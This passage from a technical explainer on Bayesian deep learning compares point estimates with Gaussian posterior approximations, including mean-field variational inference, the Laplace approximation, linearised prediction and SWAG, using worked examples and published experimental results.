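The Gaussian with the overall mean and variance is N(0.5, 3.25). It covers both peaks and is almost as good as the exact average. Variational learning, which minimises KL(q ‖ p), would give a similar Gaussian here. This Gaussian's divergence is 0.08 nats, compared with 0.53 for a Gaussian on one peak.

Gelberg and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to two equal peaks, each with a standard deviation of one, by minimising KL(q ‖ p) from a start on one of the peaks. The Gaussian stayed there only if the peaks were more than about five standard deviations apart. Otherwise it moved to the midpoint and widened, although textbooks often say that minimising KL(q ‖ p) makes a Gaussian settle on a single peak. The peaks in the example are three standard deviations apart, which is below that threshold.

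Sitting in the middle works in this example because Φ(w) changes smoothly, so the weights between a confident "yes" and a confident "no" give moderate answers. But the weights between two good networks may be useless. Gelberg and colleagues use a network of two ReLU units that computes ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x). The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the absolute value of x, but their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. The two peaks represent the same function, so covering both with one Gaussian adds nothing and makes the fit to the data worse.

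Ober gives a similar example, a line whose slope is the absolute value of w, so the posterior over w has equal peaks on either side of zero. When the peaks were 1.6 or 6 standard deviations apart, the best-fitting Gaussian predicted almost exactly as the true posterior did. At 4.8, the Gaussian spread across the gap and predicted badly, even though its KL divergence in weight space was between those of the two good cases.

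How often this happens in larger networks is unclear. Gelberg and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the nearest copy of a peak gets closer relative to the size of the weights as the layer widens. This does not settle the question, which depends on the distance relative to the width of the peaks. They also trained small classifiers of handwritten digits with an objective that accounts for the copies. Accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points with 5 hidden units and by 0.12 points, from 95.43% to 95.55%, with 30. The gain was larger in the wider network, as they predicted, but the effect is small.

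Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, studied the space between posterior peaks in image classifiers. They used variational learning to fit diagonal Gaussians to pairs of networks trained from different random seeds, then interpolated linearly between the two Gaussians' means and standard deviations. At the standard network size, accuracy at the midpoint was low, both for the single network at the mean and for the average over draws from the Gaussian.

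In networks with 16 or 32 times as many units per layer, the single network at the midpoint did much better, but the average over draws did not. At 32 times, switching from the single network to the average over draws lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points more at the midpoint than at the ends. Ryum and Kang traced this to a weaker signal. Averaging two unrelated sets of weights cut the squared size of each layer's output, relative to its input, to about a quarter. The random variation in the weights stayed the same, so it was four times as strong relative to the signal. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint largely closed the accuracy gap at 32 times.

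A Gaussian that matched the overall spread of the two peaks, as N(0.5, 3.25) does in the example, would be even wider and would probably do worse. In networks like these, a Gaussian on one peak is therefore safer than one covering two, even though the two-peak calculation strongly favours covering both.

### The same answer with less confidence

In the two-peak example, a point and a Gaussian centred on the same peak give the same answer, "yes" at 2 and "no" at −1. This is because averaging divides m by √(1 + s²), which brings the probability closer to 0.5 but cannot move it to the other side. The two therefore have the same accuracy, and the Gaussian's only advantage is in its probabilities.

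Most classifiers use the logistic function σ rather than Φ, but the two have nearly the same shape once their slopes at zero match. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) uses this to derive a standard approximation. If the network's output before σ has mean μ and variance v, the average probability is about

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, called this softening "moderation" and reported that it improved performance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that the lower confidence comes from averaging over the weights, not from a separate rule.

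The amount of softening depends on v, which depends on the input. In the fruit example, a Gaussian centred on setting A, with weights (4, 0), could give each weight a standard deviation of 2. The point gives "apple" a probability of 0.982 both for the red, round fruit in the training data and for the unfamiliar red, long one. If the two weights are independent, v is 8 for both fruits, and both probabilities fall to 0.88.

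If the weights instead vary in almost exactly opposite directions, their sum hardly changes. The red, round fruit depends only on the sum, so its probability stays at about 0.98. The red, long fruit depends on the difference, which now has a variance of 16, so its probability falls to 0.82. This Gaussian has the same width in each weight as the independent one, but its predictions are confident for the familiar fruit and less confident for the new one. Dividing every output by the same constant could not lower one probability and leave the other almost unchanged. Still, 0.82 is far from the 0.5 that comes from giving A and B equal weight.

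*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under this approximation, placing a Gaussian over all the weights of a two-class classifier, centred on their trained values, does not change the labels it predicts. The Gaussian therefore cannot reduce the trained network's accuracy, which the paper presents as a practical benefit. It also cannot improve accuracy, although Wilson considers better accuracy a "largely overlooked advantage" of averaging.

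The result has limits, so Wilson's view may still be partly right. It relies on approximating the network's output as linear in the weights across the width of the Gaussian, which is less accurate when the Gaussian is wide. With many classes, averaging can also change which label is most probable, because it can raise the probability of a label whose score is very uncertain. And variational learning can centre the Gaussian on different weights from those that ordinary training finds.

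## When is a Gaussian worse than a point?

A Gaussian does worse than a point when it averages over too many weight settings that predict badly. Even the Gaussian closest to the posterior can do this if it leaves out the dependencies between weights, as in the network of 100 products. This is clearest in linear regression, where the exact posterior is a Gaussian, so one can calculate exactly what a diagonal Gaussian gets wrong.

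### A thousand weights and one observation

Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. Each weight has a standard normal prior, the noise has variance 1, and the only observation has every input equal to 1.

For an input of all ones, the prediction is the sum of the weights. The observation reduces the variance of this sum from 1,000 to 1,000/1,001, or about 1, but it reduces the variance of each weight only from 1 to 0.999. The sum's variance falls so much because the observation gives each of the 499,500 pairs of weights a slight negative correlation of about −0.001.

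The diagonal Gaussian that minimises KL(q ‖ p) has the correct mean and gives each weight a variance of ½, the variance it would have if the other 999 were known exactly. This is half the weight's true variance. But because the Gaussian treats the weights as independent, their variances add up, and it gives their sum a variance of 500, compared with 0 for a point at the same mean.

A new observation with the same input also contains noise, so its variance is about 2 under the exact posterior, 501 under the Gaussian and 1 under the point. The earlier formula for two Gaussians with the same centre, (s² − 1 − ln s²)/2, gives KL(exact ‖ approximate) if s² is the exact variance divided by the approximate one. The divergence is 2.3 nats for the Gaussian and 0.15 for the point. If the exact posterior correctly describes what one knows, these are also the expected increases in log loss from each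 approximation. The ranking is reversed in weight space, where the Gaussian's divergence from the posterior is 343 nats and the point's is infinite.

The same calculation for other numbers of weights and observations, always with inputs of 1, shows when the Gaussian fails:

| Weights | Observations | Exact variance before noise | Gaussian's variance before noise | Gaussian's divergence (nats) | Point's divergence (nats) |
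|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 0.74 | 0.00002 |

With two weights, the Gaussian is clearly better than the point after one observation and nearly tied with it after 100. With one observation, the Gaussian is better for up to six weights and worse for seven or more. With 1,000 weights, 100 observations determine the prediction almost completely, but the Gaussian's prediction is still very uncertain.

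### Why the error is general

In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove a result about linear regression with the diagonal Gaussian that minimises KL(q ‖ p). Its variance for the prediction, before noise and averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact posterior's. They assume Gaussian noise with a known variance σ² and independent priors on the weights, each with variance 1/α.

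The proof is short. Let Λ be the inverse of the exact posterior covariance, which is αI + XᵀX/σ², where the rows of X are the N training inputs and I is the identity matrix. For any covariance C over the weights, the average variance of the prediction is

(1/N) Σ xₙᵀCxₙ = (σ²/N) [tr(ΛC) − α tr(C)]

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For the exact posterior, ΛC is the identity matrix, so tr(ΛC) equals the number of weights. The best diagonal Gaussian sets each variance to one over the matching diagonal entry of Λ, which gives the same total. The two averages therefore differ only in tr(C), the total variance of the weights. The diagonal Gaussian never has more total variance than the exact posterior, so it subtracts less and its predictions have more variance. The gap is

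(σ²α/N) × (exact total variance − diagonal total variance)

In the example this is 999 − 500 = 499, the difference between 500 and 1. The Gaussian therefore overstates the uncertainty of its predictions because it understates the uncertainty about the weights. The paper also assumes that the inputs have mean zero. The example violates this assumption, but the proof does not use it.

Odgers and colleagues also show that the ratio of the Gaussian's variance to the exact variance always averages one across the principal axes of the exact posterior. If the Gaussian overestimates the variance along some axes, it must therefore underestimate it along others. In the example, its variance is about 500 times too large along the one direction that the data determine, and half what it should be along each of the other 999.

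The point is better for inputs like the training data but can be much worse for unfamiliar ones. Suppose that a new input has 500 entries of +1 and 500 of −1. The observation gives no information about this combination, so the exact variance before noise is 1,000, whereas the Gaussian gives 500 and the point gives 0. With noise included, the Gaussian's divergence is 0.15 nats and the point's is 497.

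The theorem compares the Gaussian with the exact posterior, not with a point. A Gaussian can overstate the variance and still beat a point, as the first row of the table shows. But Odgers and colleagues compared the Gaussian with a point directly, in simulations where all the inputs lay along one line. With 1,024 weights, the diagonal Gaussian had a far higher log loss than the MAP estimate on inputs from that line, and its predictions were almost the same as the prior's. Making the Gaussian narrower by hand reduced the error.

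### From linear models to networks

Neural networks have many weights, and their loss is usually steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest, the same structure that causes trouble in the linear case. As a preliminary test, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two-layer networks with 16 and 512 units per layer on points from a sine curve. Both networks fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the larger one was much less certain of its predictions where it had data. There was no exact posterior to compare against, so the test shows only that uncertainty grew with network size.

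Theory for very wide networks supports the same conclusion. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that, as the number of hidden units grows without limit, the mean prediction of the best diagonal Gaussian converges to zero whatever the data. The paper's experiments suggest that the variance also returns to the prior's. Any reasonably trained single network would predict better than this Gaussian. The failure is worse than in linear regression, where the diagonal Gaussian at least has the correct mean.

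*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) also makes a theoretical case for diagonal Gaussians, arguing that they are less restrictive in deep networks than in shallow ones. If a weight c in one layer multiplies weights a and b from the layer below, the network's output depends on ac and bc. These products share c, so they can be correlated even when a, b and c are independent. Farquhar proves that in fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, some diagonal Gaussian can match any predictive distribution as closely as one likes if the network is wide enough.

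The two proofs are compatible because Farquhar's shows that a good diagonal Gaussian exists, while the other describes the Gaussian that minimising KL(q ‖ p) selects. Farquhar does not claim to show that variational learning finds the good one. For a network of ordinary width, neither theorem settles whether the Gaussian that training finds will perform better than a point.

### Ridges that curve

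Adding correlations to the Gaussian would completely solve the problem in linear regression but not in a neural network, because many of the network's regions of good weights are curved. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's function unchanged, so varying a traces out a curved ridge of equally good weights.

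*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-weight network, f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x). For positive x and positive w₂, this is a line with slope w₁w₂. If the data fix the slope at 1, then (1, 1), (2, ½) and (½, 2) all fit equally well, and the ridge is the curve w₁w₂ = 1. A Gaussian centred on (1, 1) can only stretch along a straight line, and the tangent to the ridge there is the line of points (1 + t, 1 − t). At these points the network's slope is 1 − t², so it falls to 0.75 at t = 0.5 and to 0 at t = 1.

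More data would narrow the posterior across the ridge but not along it. The usual Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with its width set by the curvature of the loss, so along the ridge it stays as wide as the prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, moving one standard deviation from (1, 1) along the tangent to the ridge halves the slope. The point approximation avoids this error because it uses only the weights (1, 1).

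The result also depends on where along the ridge training stops. The weights (2, ½) give the same function, but a step of the same length along the ridge's tangent from there lowers the slope only to 0.76. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get Gaussians that make different predictions.

The damage can be severe in larger networks. Roy and colleagues fitted a Laplace approximation to a network with 44,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits, and averaged the predictions of networks drawn from it. Accuracy was 14.6%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The log loss was 3.81, worse than the 2.30 from giving every digit a probability of 0.1. Accuracy on pictures of clothing was 9.8%. Roy and colleagues then built each draw from small steps that avoided the ridge directions and moved only in directions that change the network's outputs on the training data. Accuracy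 rose to 98.7% on digits and 90.6% on clothing, so the trained weights did not cause the poor results.

They also found that the problem eased when they added training data without adding weights, which leaves fewer directions unconstrained. A tighter prior also helps. For a larger network trained on colour photographs, they needed a very tight prior to get meaningful draws at all, and accuracy was still only 71.7%. A tight prior also shrinks the predictions' uncertainty almost to zero, which removes most of the difference between the Gaussian and a point.

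Hauberg describes the same pattern more generally in the August 2026 lecture slides *Bayesian deep learning*. Laplace approximations worked tolerably on small networks but fail on larger ones, and other Bayesian approximations behave similarly.

### Posteriors that do not become Gaussian

In many statistical models a Gaussian is a safe approximation once there are enough data, because the posterior approaches a Gaussian. This requires the model to be regular, meaning that different weights always give different predictions and that a small change to the weights in any direction has an effect detectable from the data. Models that fail either condition, including neural networks, are singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe them.

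Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, give the example of a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that computes *a* tanh(*bx*). If the true function is zero everywhere, the network is correct whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0. These settings form a cross made up of the two axes, and no Gaussian has that shape.

For small weights, tanh(bx) is about bx, so the output is about abx and the expected loss rises in proportion to a²b². With n observations, the posterior near the centre of the cross therefore behaves roughly like

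exp(−c n a²b²)

for some constant c. A Gaussian would have a sum of squares in the exponent, so it would fall off in every direction. The product a²b² stays at zero along both axes however large n becomes. Watanabe's general result is similar. After a suitable change of coordinates, the posterior of a singular model with plenty of data becomes a mixture of terms whose exponents are products of powers.

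Wei and Lau also plot the posterior when the true a and b are both non-zero. Two settings are then correct, (a, b) and (−a, −b), and with unlimited data the posterior's peak at each would become Gaussian. But with 5,000 observations the posterior was still far from Gaussian, even though the network has only two weights.

When the posterior is singular, there is more reason to average over it but less reason to use a Gaussian to do so. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) explains Watanabe's result for large n. The exact Bayesian model average has an expected error of about λ/n, measured by KL divergence from the truth, and the MAP estimate has an expected error of about C/n. In a regular model with d weights, λ and C both equal d/2, so to a first approximation averaging gains nothing. In a singular model, C is generally larger than λ, so averaging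 has lower error. This assumes that some setting of the weights is exactly right, and the theory does not strictly cover ReLU networks. The result also does not cover averaging over a Gaussian.

Murfet and colleagues tested this on small regression networks by treating only the last one or two layers as uncertain. Averaging over draws from a sampler consistently gave a lower error than the MAP estimate. Laplace approximations did far worse than both. Even when only the last layer was uncertain, their error was at least 200 times that of the MAP estimate.

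That last comparison is weak evidence against Gaussians. With the earlier layers fixed, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, so under a Gaussian prior the posterior over those weights is exactly Gaussian. A correct Laplace approximation should have matched the sampler, so such a large gap suggests a problem with how the approximation was computed or scaled rather than with the shape of the posterior.

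### What makes an approximate belief better?

In the 1,000-weight example, the Gaussian is closer to the posterior in weight space, but the point gives better predictions for familiar inputs. Deciding which is the better approximation requires a standard, which the classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning do not provide.

One of those arguments, due to Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes, derives the laws of probability from a few consistency conditions on degrees of belief. Another, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, shows that anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money (a "Dutch book"). Both arguments class reasoning as either rational or irrational. Farquhar points out that approximate Bayesian inference, "the only kind anybody does", then counts as irrational. This is equally true of a point, a poor Gaussian and an excellent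 one, so the arguments can't help anyone choose between them.

Farquhar tried to turn the betting argument into a matter of degree by asking how much money each approximation would lose. The expected loss depends on which bets come up and what is at stake, as well as on the approximation. The largest possible loss depends only on the single worst belief, and exact Bayesian reasoning does not minimise it anyway.

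There are many ways to measure an approximation's distance from the exact posterior, which may seem a more natural standard for judging it. One can use KL divergence in either direction, or a different measure, and apply it to weights, functions or predictions. Farquhar notes that the ranking of approximations depends on this choice and sees no principled way to make it. Wei and Lau add that prediction error can be arbitrarily high even when the quantity that variational learning minimises is close to its best possible value. For simplified networks without nonlinear functions, earlier work had found that a good value of this quantity guarantees good predictions in some cases but not in others.

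Farquhar's answer is to judge an approximation by its expected utility on a task. This needs a distribution of cases that the model will face and a loss L that reflects what matters in them:

expected utility = −E[L(y, ŷ)]

Here we draw an input x and its true outcome y from the distribution of cases, a setting w from the approximate posterior, and a prediction ŷ from p(y | x, w). This places approximations on a scale rather than in two classes, and lets us compare a point directly with a Gaussian.

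Farquhar acknowledges that this standard has drawbacks. It assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. A ranking on one dataset may not hold on another, so no amount of testing can prove that one approximation is better in general. The standard also relies on average performance over repeated cases, an idea more often associated with the frequentist statistics that Bayesians traditionally reject. Farquhar replies that a Bayesian who wants to predict anything must assume some connection between past and future data.

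A network can also score well on an ordinary test set despite having a poor posterior. Farquhar therefore recommends tasks that depend on specifically Bayesian abilities, such as learning from data that arrive in stages, where the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. A variational network can classify handwritten digits almost perfectly when trained on them all together, which is enough for someone who only needs to classify digits. But when the digits arrive a few classes at a time, it forgets the earlier ones so badly that it does no better than chance.

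Wilson, an examiner of Farquhar's thesis, argues that anyone tempted to reject an approximate Bayesian method because it is imperfect should ask "what is the alternative?", since the alternative may represent the predictive distribution even more poorly. This is a fair reply to critics who compare a Gaussian only with the exact posterior, which is unavailable. But although a point represents less about the weights than a Gaussian does, its predictive distribution can be closer to the exact one, as it is for familiar inputs in the 1,000-weight example. One could also use a narrower Gaussian or a deep ensemble instead of a point.

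Expected utility gives Wilson's question a definite answer once someone specifies the task. Suppose we judge the 1,000-weight model by its log loss on a mixture of inputs that are all ones and inputs that are half +1 and half −1. The Gaussian is better if more than about 0.4% of the inputs are of the unfamiliar kind, and the point is better otherwise. Someone who needs only a best guess has no reason to prefer either, because the two have the same mean.

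## What is gained by fitting a Gaussian around a trained network?

Training a network as usual and then fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights takes less compute than other ways of getting a Gaussian over the weights. The Laplace approximation sets the Gaussian's width from the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, and SWAG sets it from the path SGD follows late in training. In most tests, both give better log loss and calibration than a single network, while the width itself barely changes accuracy. However, rescaling the single network's outputs often does almost as well.

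### The Laplace approximation in one dimension

The method dates from the eighteenth century, and MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used it to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Let L(w) be the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, which ordinary training minimises. At the MAP estimate ŵ the slope of L is zero, so near ŵ

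L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½h(w − ŵ)²

where h is the curvature. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and putting this approximation in the exponent gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and variance 1/h. With many weights, the Hessian H replaces h, and the covariance is its inverse, H⁻¹. To predict, one averages the network's predictions over this Gaussian.

Suppose that a network judges fruit by colour alone and gives "apple" the probability σ(w × colour). The training data are again a red apple (colour +1) and a green fruit that is not an apple (colour −1), and the prior for w has mean zero and standard deviation 2. Leaving out a constant,

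L(w) = 2 ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) + w²/8

This is lowest at ŵ = 1.48. The curvature there is 0.55, with 0.30 from the data and 0.25 from the prior. The Laplace approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean 1.48 and variance 1/0.55 = 1.81.

For another red fruit, the point mass gives "apple" a probability of 0.815. The Gaussian gives 0.756, using the earlier formula for averaging σ, and the exact posterior gives 0.783. The point mass is therefore too high and the Gaussian too low, by about the same amount. The Gaussian's probability is too low because the exact posterior is skewed towards large weights, which fit the data well.

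The difference is much larger for a fruit with colour +3, a deeper red than any in the training data. The point mass gives a probability of 0.988, the Gaussian 0.837 and the exact posterior 0.876. If the exact posterior is right, using the Gaussian instead adds 0.006 to the expected log loss, and using the point mass adds 0.19.

The same Gaussian gives an estimate of p(D), the integral that makes Bayes' rule hard to compute:

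p(D) ≈ exp(−L(ŵ)) √(2π/h)

where L now includes the constant from the prior. In the example this gives 0.340, and the exact value is 0.349. MacKay called p(D) the "evidence" and used it to compare models, because it penalises those that are more flexible than the data require. MacKay found that it correlated well with generalisation when the models suited the problem. Today it is also a way to choose the width of the prior without held-out data.

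### A curvature that is never negative

In a deep network, training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The variance of the fitted Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature, so negative curvature would imply a negative variance, which is impossible. For example, a network with one weight w, output w² and a target of 1 has a loss of ½(w² − 1)² and a curvature of 6w² − 2. If training stops at w = 0.5, the curvature is −0.5 and the variance would be −2.

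The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton approximation. The curvature of the loss for one example has two parts:

(how fast the output changes with the weight)² × (curvature of the loss in the output) + (curvature of the output in the weight) × (slope of the loss in the output)

Gauss-Newton drops the part after the plus sign, which is the only part that can be negative with the usual losses. In the example, this leaves (2w)², which is 1 at w = 0.5. At the minimum, w = 1, the full curvature and the Gauss-Newton value are both 4, because the slope of the loss is zero there.

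Gauss-Newton drops the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's curvature. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, justify this by treating the output as a linear function of the weights, which has no curvature. On their reading, Gauss-Newton replaces the network with its linear expansion around the trained weights, and the Gaussian describes belief about that simpler model. They prefer this justification to assuming that the network fits every training example perfectly, which they point out is unrealistic and would be a sign of overfitting.

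### Storing the covariance

Most networks need a covariance approximation between a full matrix, which is too large to store, and a diagonal one, which ignores the dependences between weights.

The Kronecker-factored version keeps dependences between weights in the same layer but ignores those between layers. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Treating the inputs and output gradients as independent lets one build the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, the two matrices together have about as many distinct entries as a diagonal version stores, roughly a million.

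*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compared the versions on a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, with three runs of each. The log loss was 0.302 for the diagonal version, 0.282 for the Kronecker-factored one and 0.285 for the full matrix. Accuracy was between 89.4% and 89.9% for all three. The Kronecker-factored version took slightly longer to predict than the diagonal one, while the full matrix took twice as long.

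One can also fit the Gaussian to only the last layer's weights and leave the others at their trained values. For networks that were already trained, Daxberger and colleagues found that this typically worked better than a Gaussian over all the weights. Their software does this by default, using the Kronecker factors and a prior width chosen after training by maximising the evidence. Choosing the prior width after training makes the method less strictly Bayesian, because the prior that sets the Gaussian's width can differ from the one that weight decay implied during training.

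### Why sampled weights can predict badly

Averaging predictions over networks drawn from the Gaussian, the obvious way to predict with it, can fail badly. When Roy and colleagues did this, their accuracy on digits was close to chance.

Immer and colleagues show why with a two-weight classifier that computes 5 tanh(wx + b), trained on data that switch from one class to the other as x increases. Under the true posterior, the slope w is almost certainly positive. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric around the trained value and wide enough to include negative slopes. A network sampled with a negative slope predicts the classes the wrong way round.

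Their solution is to keep the Gaussian but predict with the linear expansion of the network:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

Here f(x, ŵ) is the trained network's output, and J(x) lists how fast that output changes with each weight. The expansion is linear only in the weights, so the prediction can still be a complicated function of the input.

The expansion also solves the problem of the curved ridge from the previous section, where moving along the tangent at (1, 1) lowered the slope w₁w₂ below its correct value of 1. The linear expansion of w₁w₂ around (1, 1) is w₁ + w₂ − 1, which equals 1 everywhere on that tangent. A Gaussian that is very wide along the ridge therefore does not harm predictions made with the expansion.

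Immer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Sampling from the Gaussian and using the linear expansion gave very different results:

| Prediction method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.605 | 6.6 |
| Gaussian, sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 | 9.5 |
| Gaussian, linear expansion | 81.4% | 0.601 | 8.4 |
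| Linear expansion as a Gaussian process | 81.0% | 0.555 | 1.7 |

The linear expansion made the Gaussian's predictions much better, but they were still hardly better than the trained network's. The log loss was the same within the error, and the calibration was worse. Treating the linear model as a Gaussian process gave a clear improvement. This version avoids the Kronecker approximation but can use only some of the training data, here 3,200 images. Immer and colleagues attribute its better calibration to the full covariance it uses implicitly.

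On eight small classification datasets, the linear expansion had a lower log loss than the trained network on three and a higher one on five. The largest proportional improvement was on radar data, where the loss fell from 0.35 to 0.29, but on handwritten digits it rose from 0.094 to 0.250. Sampled weights did worse than the trained network on all eight datasets.

### Why accuracy hardly changes

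The linear expansion shows why the Gaussian is unlikely to improve accuracy much. Its mean is ŵ, so w − ŵ averages to zero and the average output is f(x, ŵ), the same as the trained network's. The Gaussian adds only a variance, J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ.

In regression, the best guess therefore stays the same and only the error bars widen. In classification, the variance makes the probabilities less extreme. It can change the predicted label only when there are more than two classes, and mostly when the top classes have similar probabilities.

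Immer and colleagues reported one notable increase in accuracy, from 91.4% to 92.3% on pictures of clothing. However, they chose the prior's width separately for each method. This width also determines the weight decay in training, so part of the increase may come from training the network differently.

The output's variance can be useful even when the best guess is unchanged. Using it also takes little computation, because the output has few dimensions. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, note that working with the outputs avoids drawing many large sets of weights.

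### Confidence far from the data

The strongest theoretical result supporting these Gaussians concerns inputs unlike any in the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its score grows in proportion to distance far enough along any straight line. The probability the network gives to one label then approaches 1, even when the training data provide little information about such inputs.

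With a Gaussian over the weights, the standard deviation of the score also grows in proportion to distance. The softened score is μ / √(1 + πv/8), where μ is the score's mean and v its variance. At large distances, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the softened score levels off. In the colour example, the probability of "apple" approaches 1 as the red deepens with a single point estimate, but never rises above about 0.85 with the Gaussian.

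*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* proves that Gaussian approximations fix this overconfidence, and that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough. The result concerns confidence at extreme distances from the training data. The level at which confidence settles there depends on the Gaussian's width, so a narrow Gaussian could still leave the network 99% sure about a meaningless input.

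Results are mixed for less extreme inputs. Daxberger and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, scenes and objects from other classes. The trained networks' average confidence on these unfamiliar images was 76%. The default Laplace approximation lowered it to 69%, and a variant they selected for robustness lowered it to 56%.

But lower confidence on unfamiliar images helps only if confidence falls less on familiar ones. The trained network had a 92.1% chance of giving a random unfamiliar image lower confidence than a random familiar one. With the two Laplace approximations, the chance was 92.2% and 92.4%, which is no real improvement. A deep ensemble of five networks reached 94.0%.

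### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fit a Gaussian without computing curvature. They start from a trained or partly trained network and continue SGD with a fairly high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss instead of settling. They record the weights, typically once per pass through the data, and update a running mean of each weight and of its square.

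The mean of the recorded weights, w̄, becomes the centre of the Gaussian. An earlier method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), uses these averaged weights as a single network. SWAG adds the covariance

½ [diagonal variances + D Dᵀ / (K − 1)]

The diagonal variances come from the running means. The K columns of the matrix D are the last K recorded weight vectors, each minus the running mean at the time, with K = 20 in the main experiments. The product DDᵀ describes how the weights varied together. The factor of ½ is there because both parts of the sum include each weight's variance.

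Maddox and colleagues usually predict by averaging over 30 draws from this Gaussian. Many image networks contain layers that standardise signals using averages over the training data. These averages must be recomputed for every draw, and skipping this step noticeably raised the log loss.

An example with two weights shows what the extra part of the covariance adds. Suppose that the recorded weights are (1.2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.8, 1.2), so their sum is always 2 and has zero variance. A diagonal Gaussian with the same variances for each weight gives the sum a variance of 0.053. SWAG gives it half that, 0.027, if deviations are measured from the final mean. SWAG therefore reduces the error caused by ignoring dependences between weights but can't remove it, because half of its covariance is still diagonal.

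SWAG is less closely related to the posterior than the Laplace approximation is. The posterior does not depend on the learning rate, but a higher learning rate makes the weights move further and so widens SWAG's Gaussian. Under certain assumptions, the Gaussian matches the posterior at a particular learning rate, but Maddox and colleagues found that those assumptions fail for deep networks. They recommend choosing the rate by the loss on held-out data.

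Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG matched the posterior well in a few directions. In a large image network, the recorded weights varied most in the directions where the posterior was widest. But 20 deviations span at most 20 directions out of millions, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most of the others.

### What the SWAG experiments found

Because SWAG's centre is not the ordinary trained network, a fair test of its width compares it with the averaged weights used alone. Maddox and colleagues also compared it with temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. These are their results for a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes:

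| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 80.8% | 0.796 | 4.8 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace, sampled | 80.9% | 0.769 | 3.8 |
| Averaged weights (SWA) | 82.4% | 0.668 | 6.8 |
| Averaged weights with temperature scaling | 82.4% | 0.613 | 2.2 |
| SWAG | 82.2% | 0.608 | 1.1 |

SWAG raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over ordinary training, but so did the averaged weights alone, without a Gaussian. Across 11 combinations of network and test set, SWAG's accuracy was always within half a point of the averaged weights' accuracy, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

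The width of the Gaussian mattered more for log loss, which was lower for SWAG than for the averaged weights in 10 of the 11 cases. On ImageNet, SWAG lowered the loss from 0.866 to 0.830 for one network and from 0.868 to 0.821 for another. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, lowered the loss of the averaged weights to 0.836 and 0.823, so it achieved most of the improvement on familiar data.

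SWAG had a clearer advantage on shifted data. Maddox and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs. For the wide network, the log loss was 1.005 with the averaged weights, 0.971 with temperature scaling and 0.871 with SWAG. Accuracy was 77.5% for the averaged weights and 77.1% for SWAG. A temperature chosen on one kind of image may not suit another, but SWAG's draws can disagree more as the images become less familiar.

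SWAG also improved language models of that period, which were small recurrent networks. Perplexity fell from 65.0 with the averaged weights to 64.1 with SWAG on the WikiText-2 collection of articles, and from 56.7 to 56.3 on another collection, Penn Treebank.

A deep ensemble is a harder baseline to beat. With another network on CIFAR-100, SWAG had a log loss of 0.660 and an accuracy of 79.9%. An ensemble of three ordinary networks was more accurate (82.1%) but had a worse log loss (0.692). With five networks, the ensemble's log loss fell to 0.648, better than SWAG's. An ensemble of three SWAG Gaussians had a lower log loss than either, at 0.618.

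### How Laplace compared in 2021

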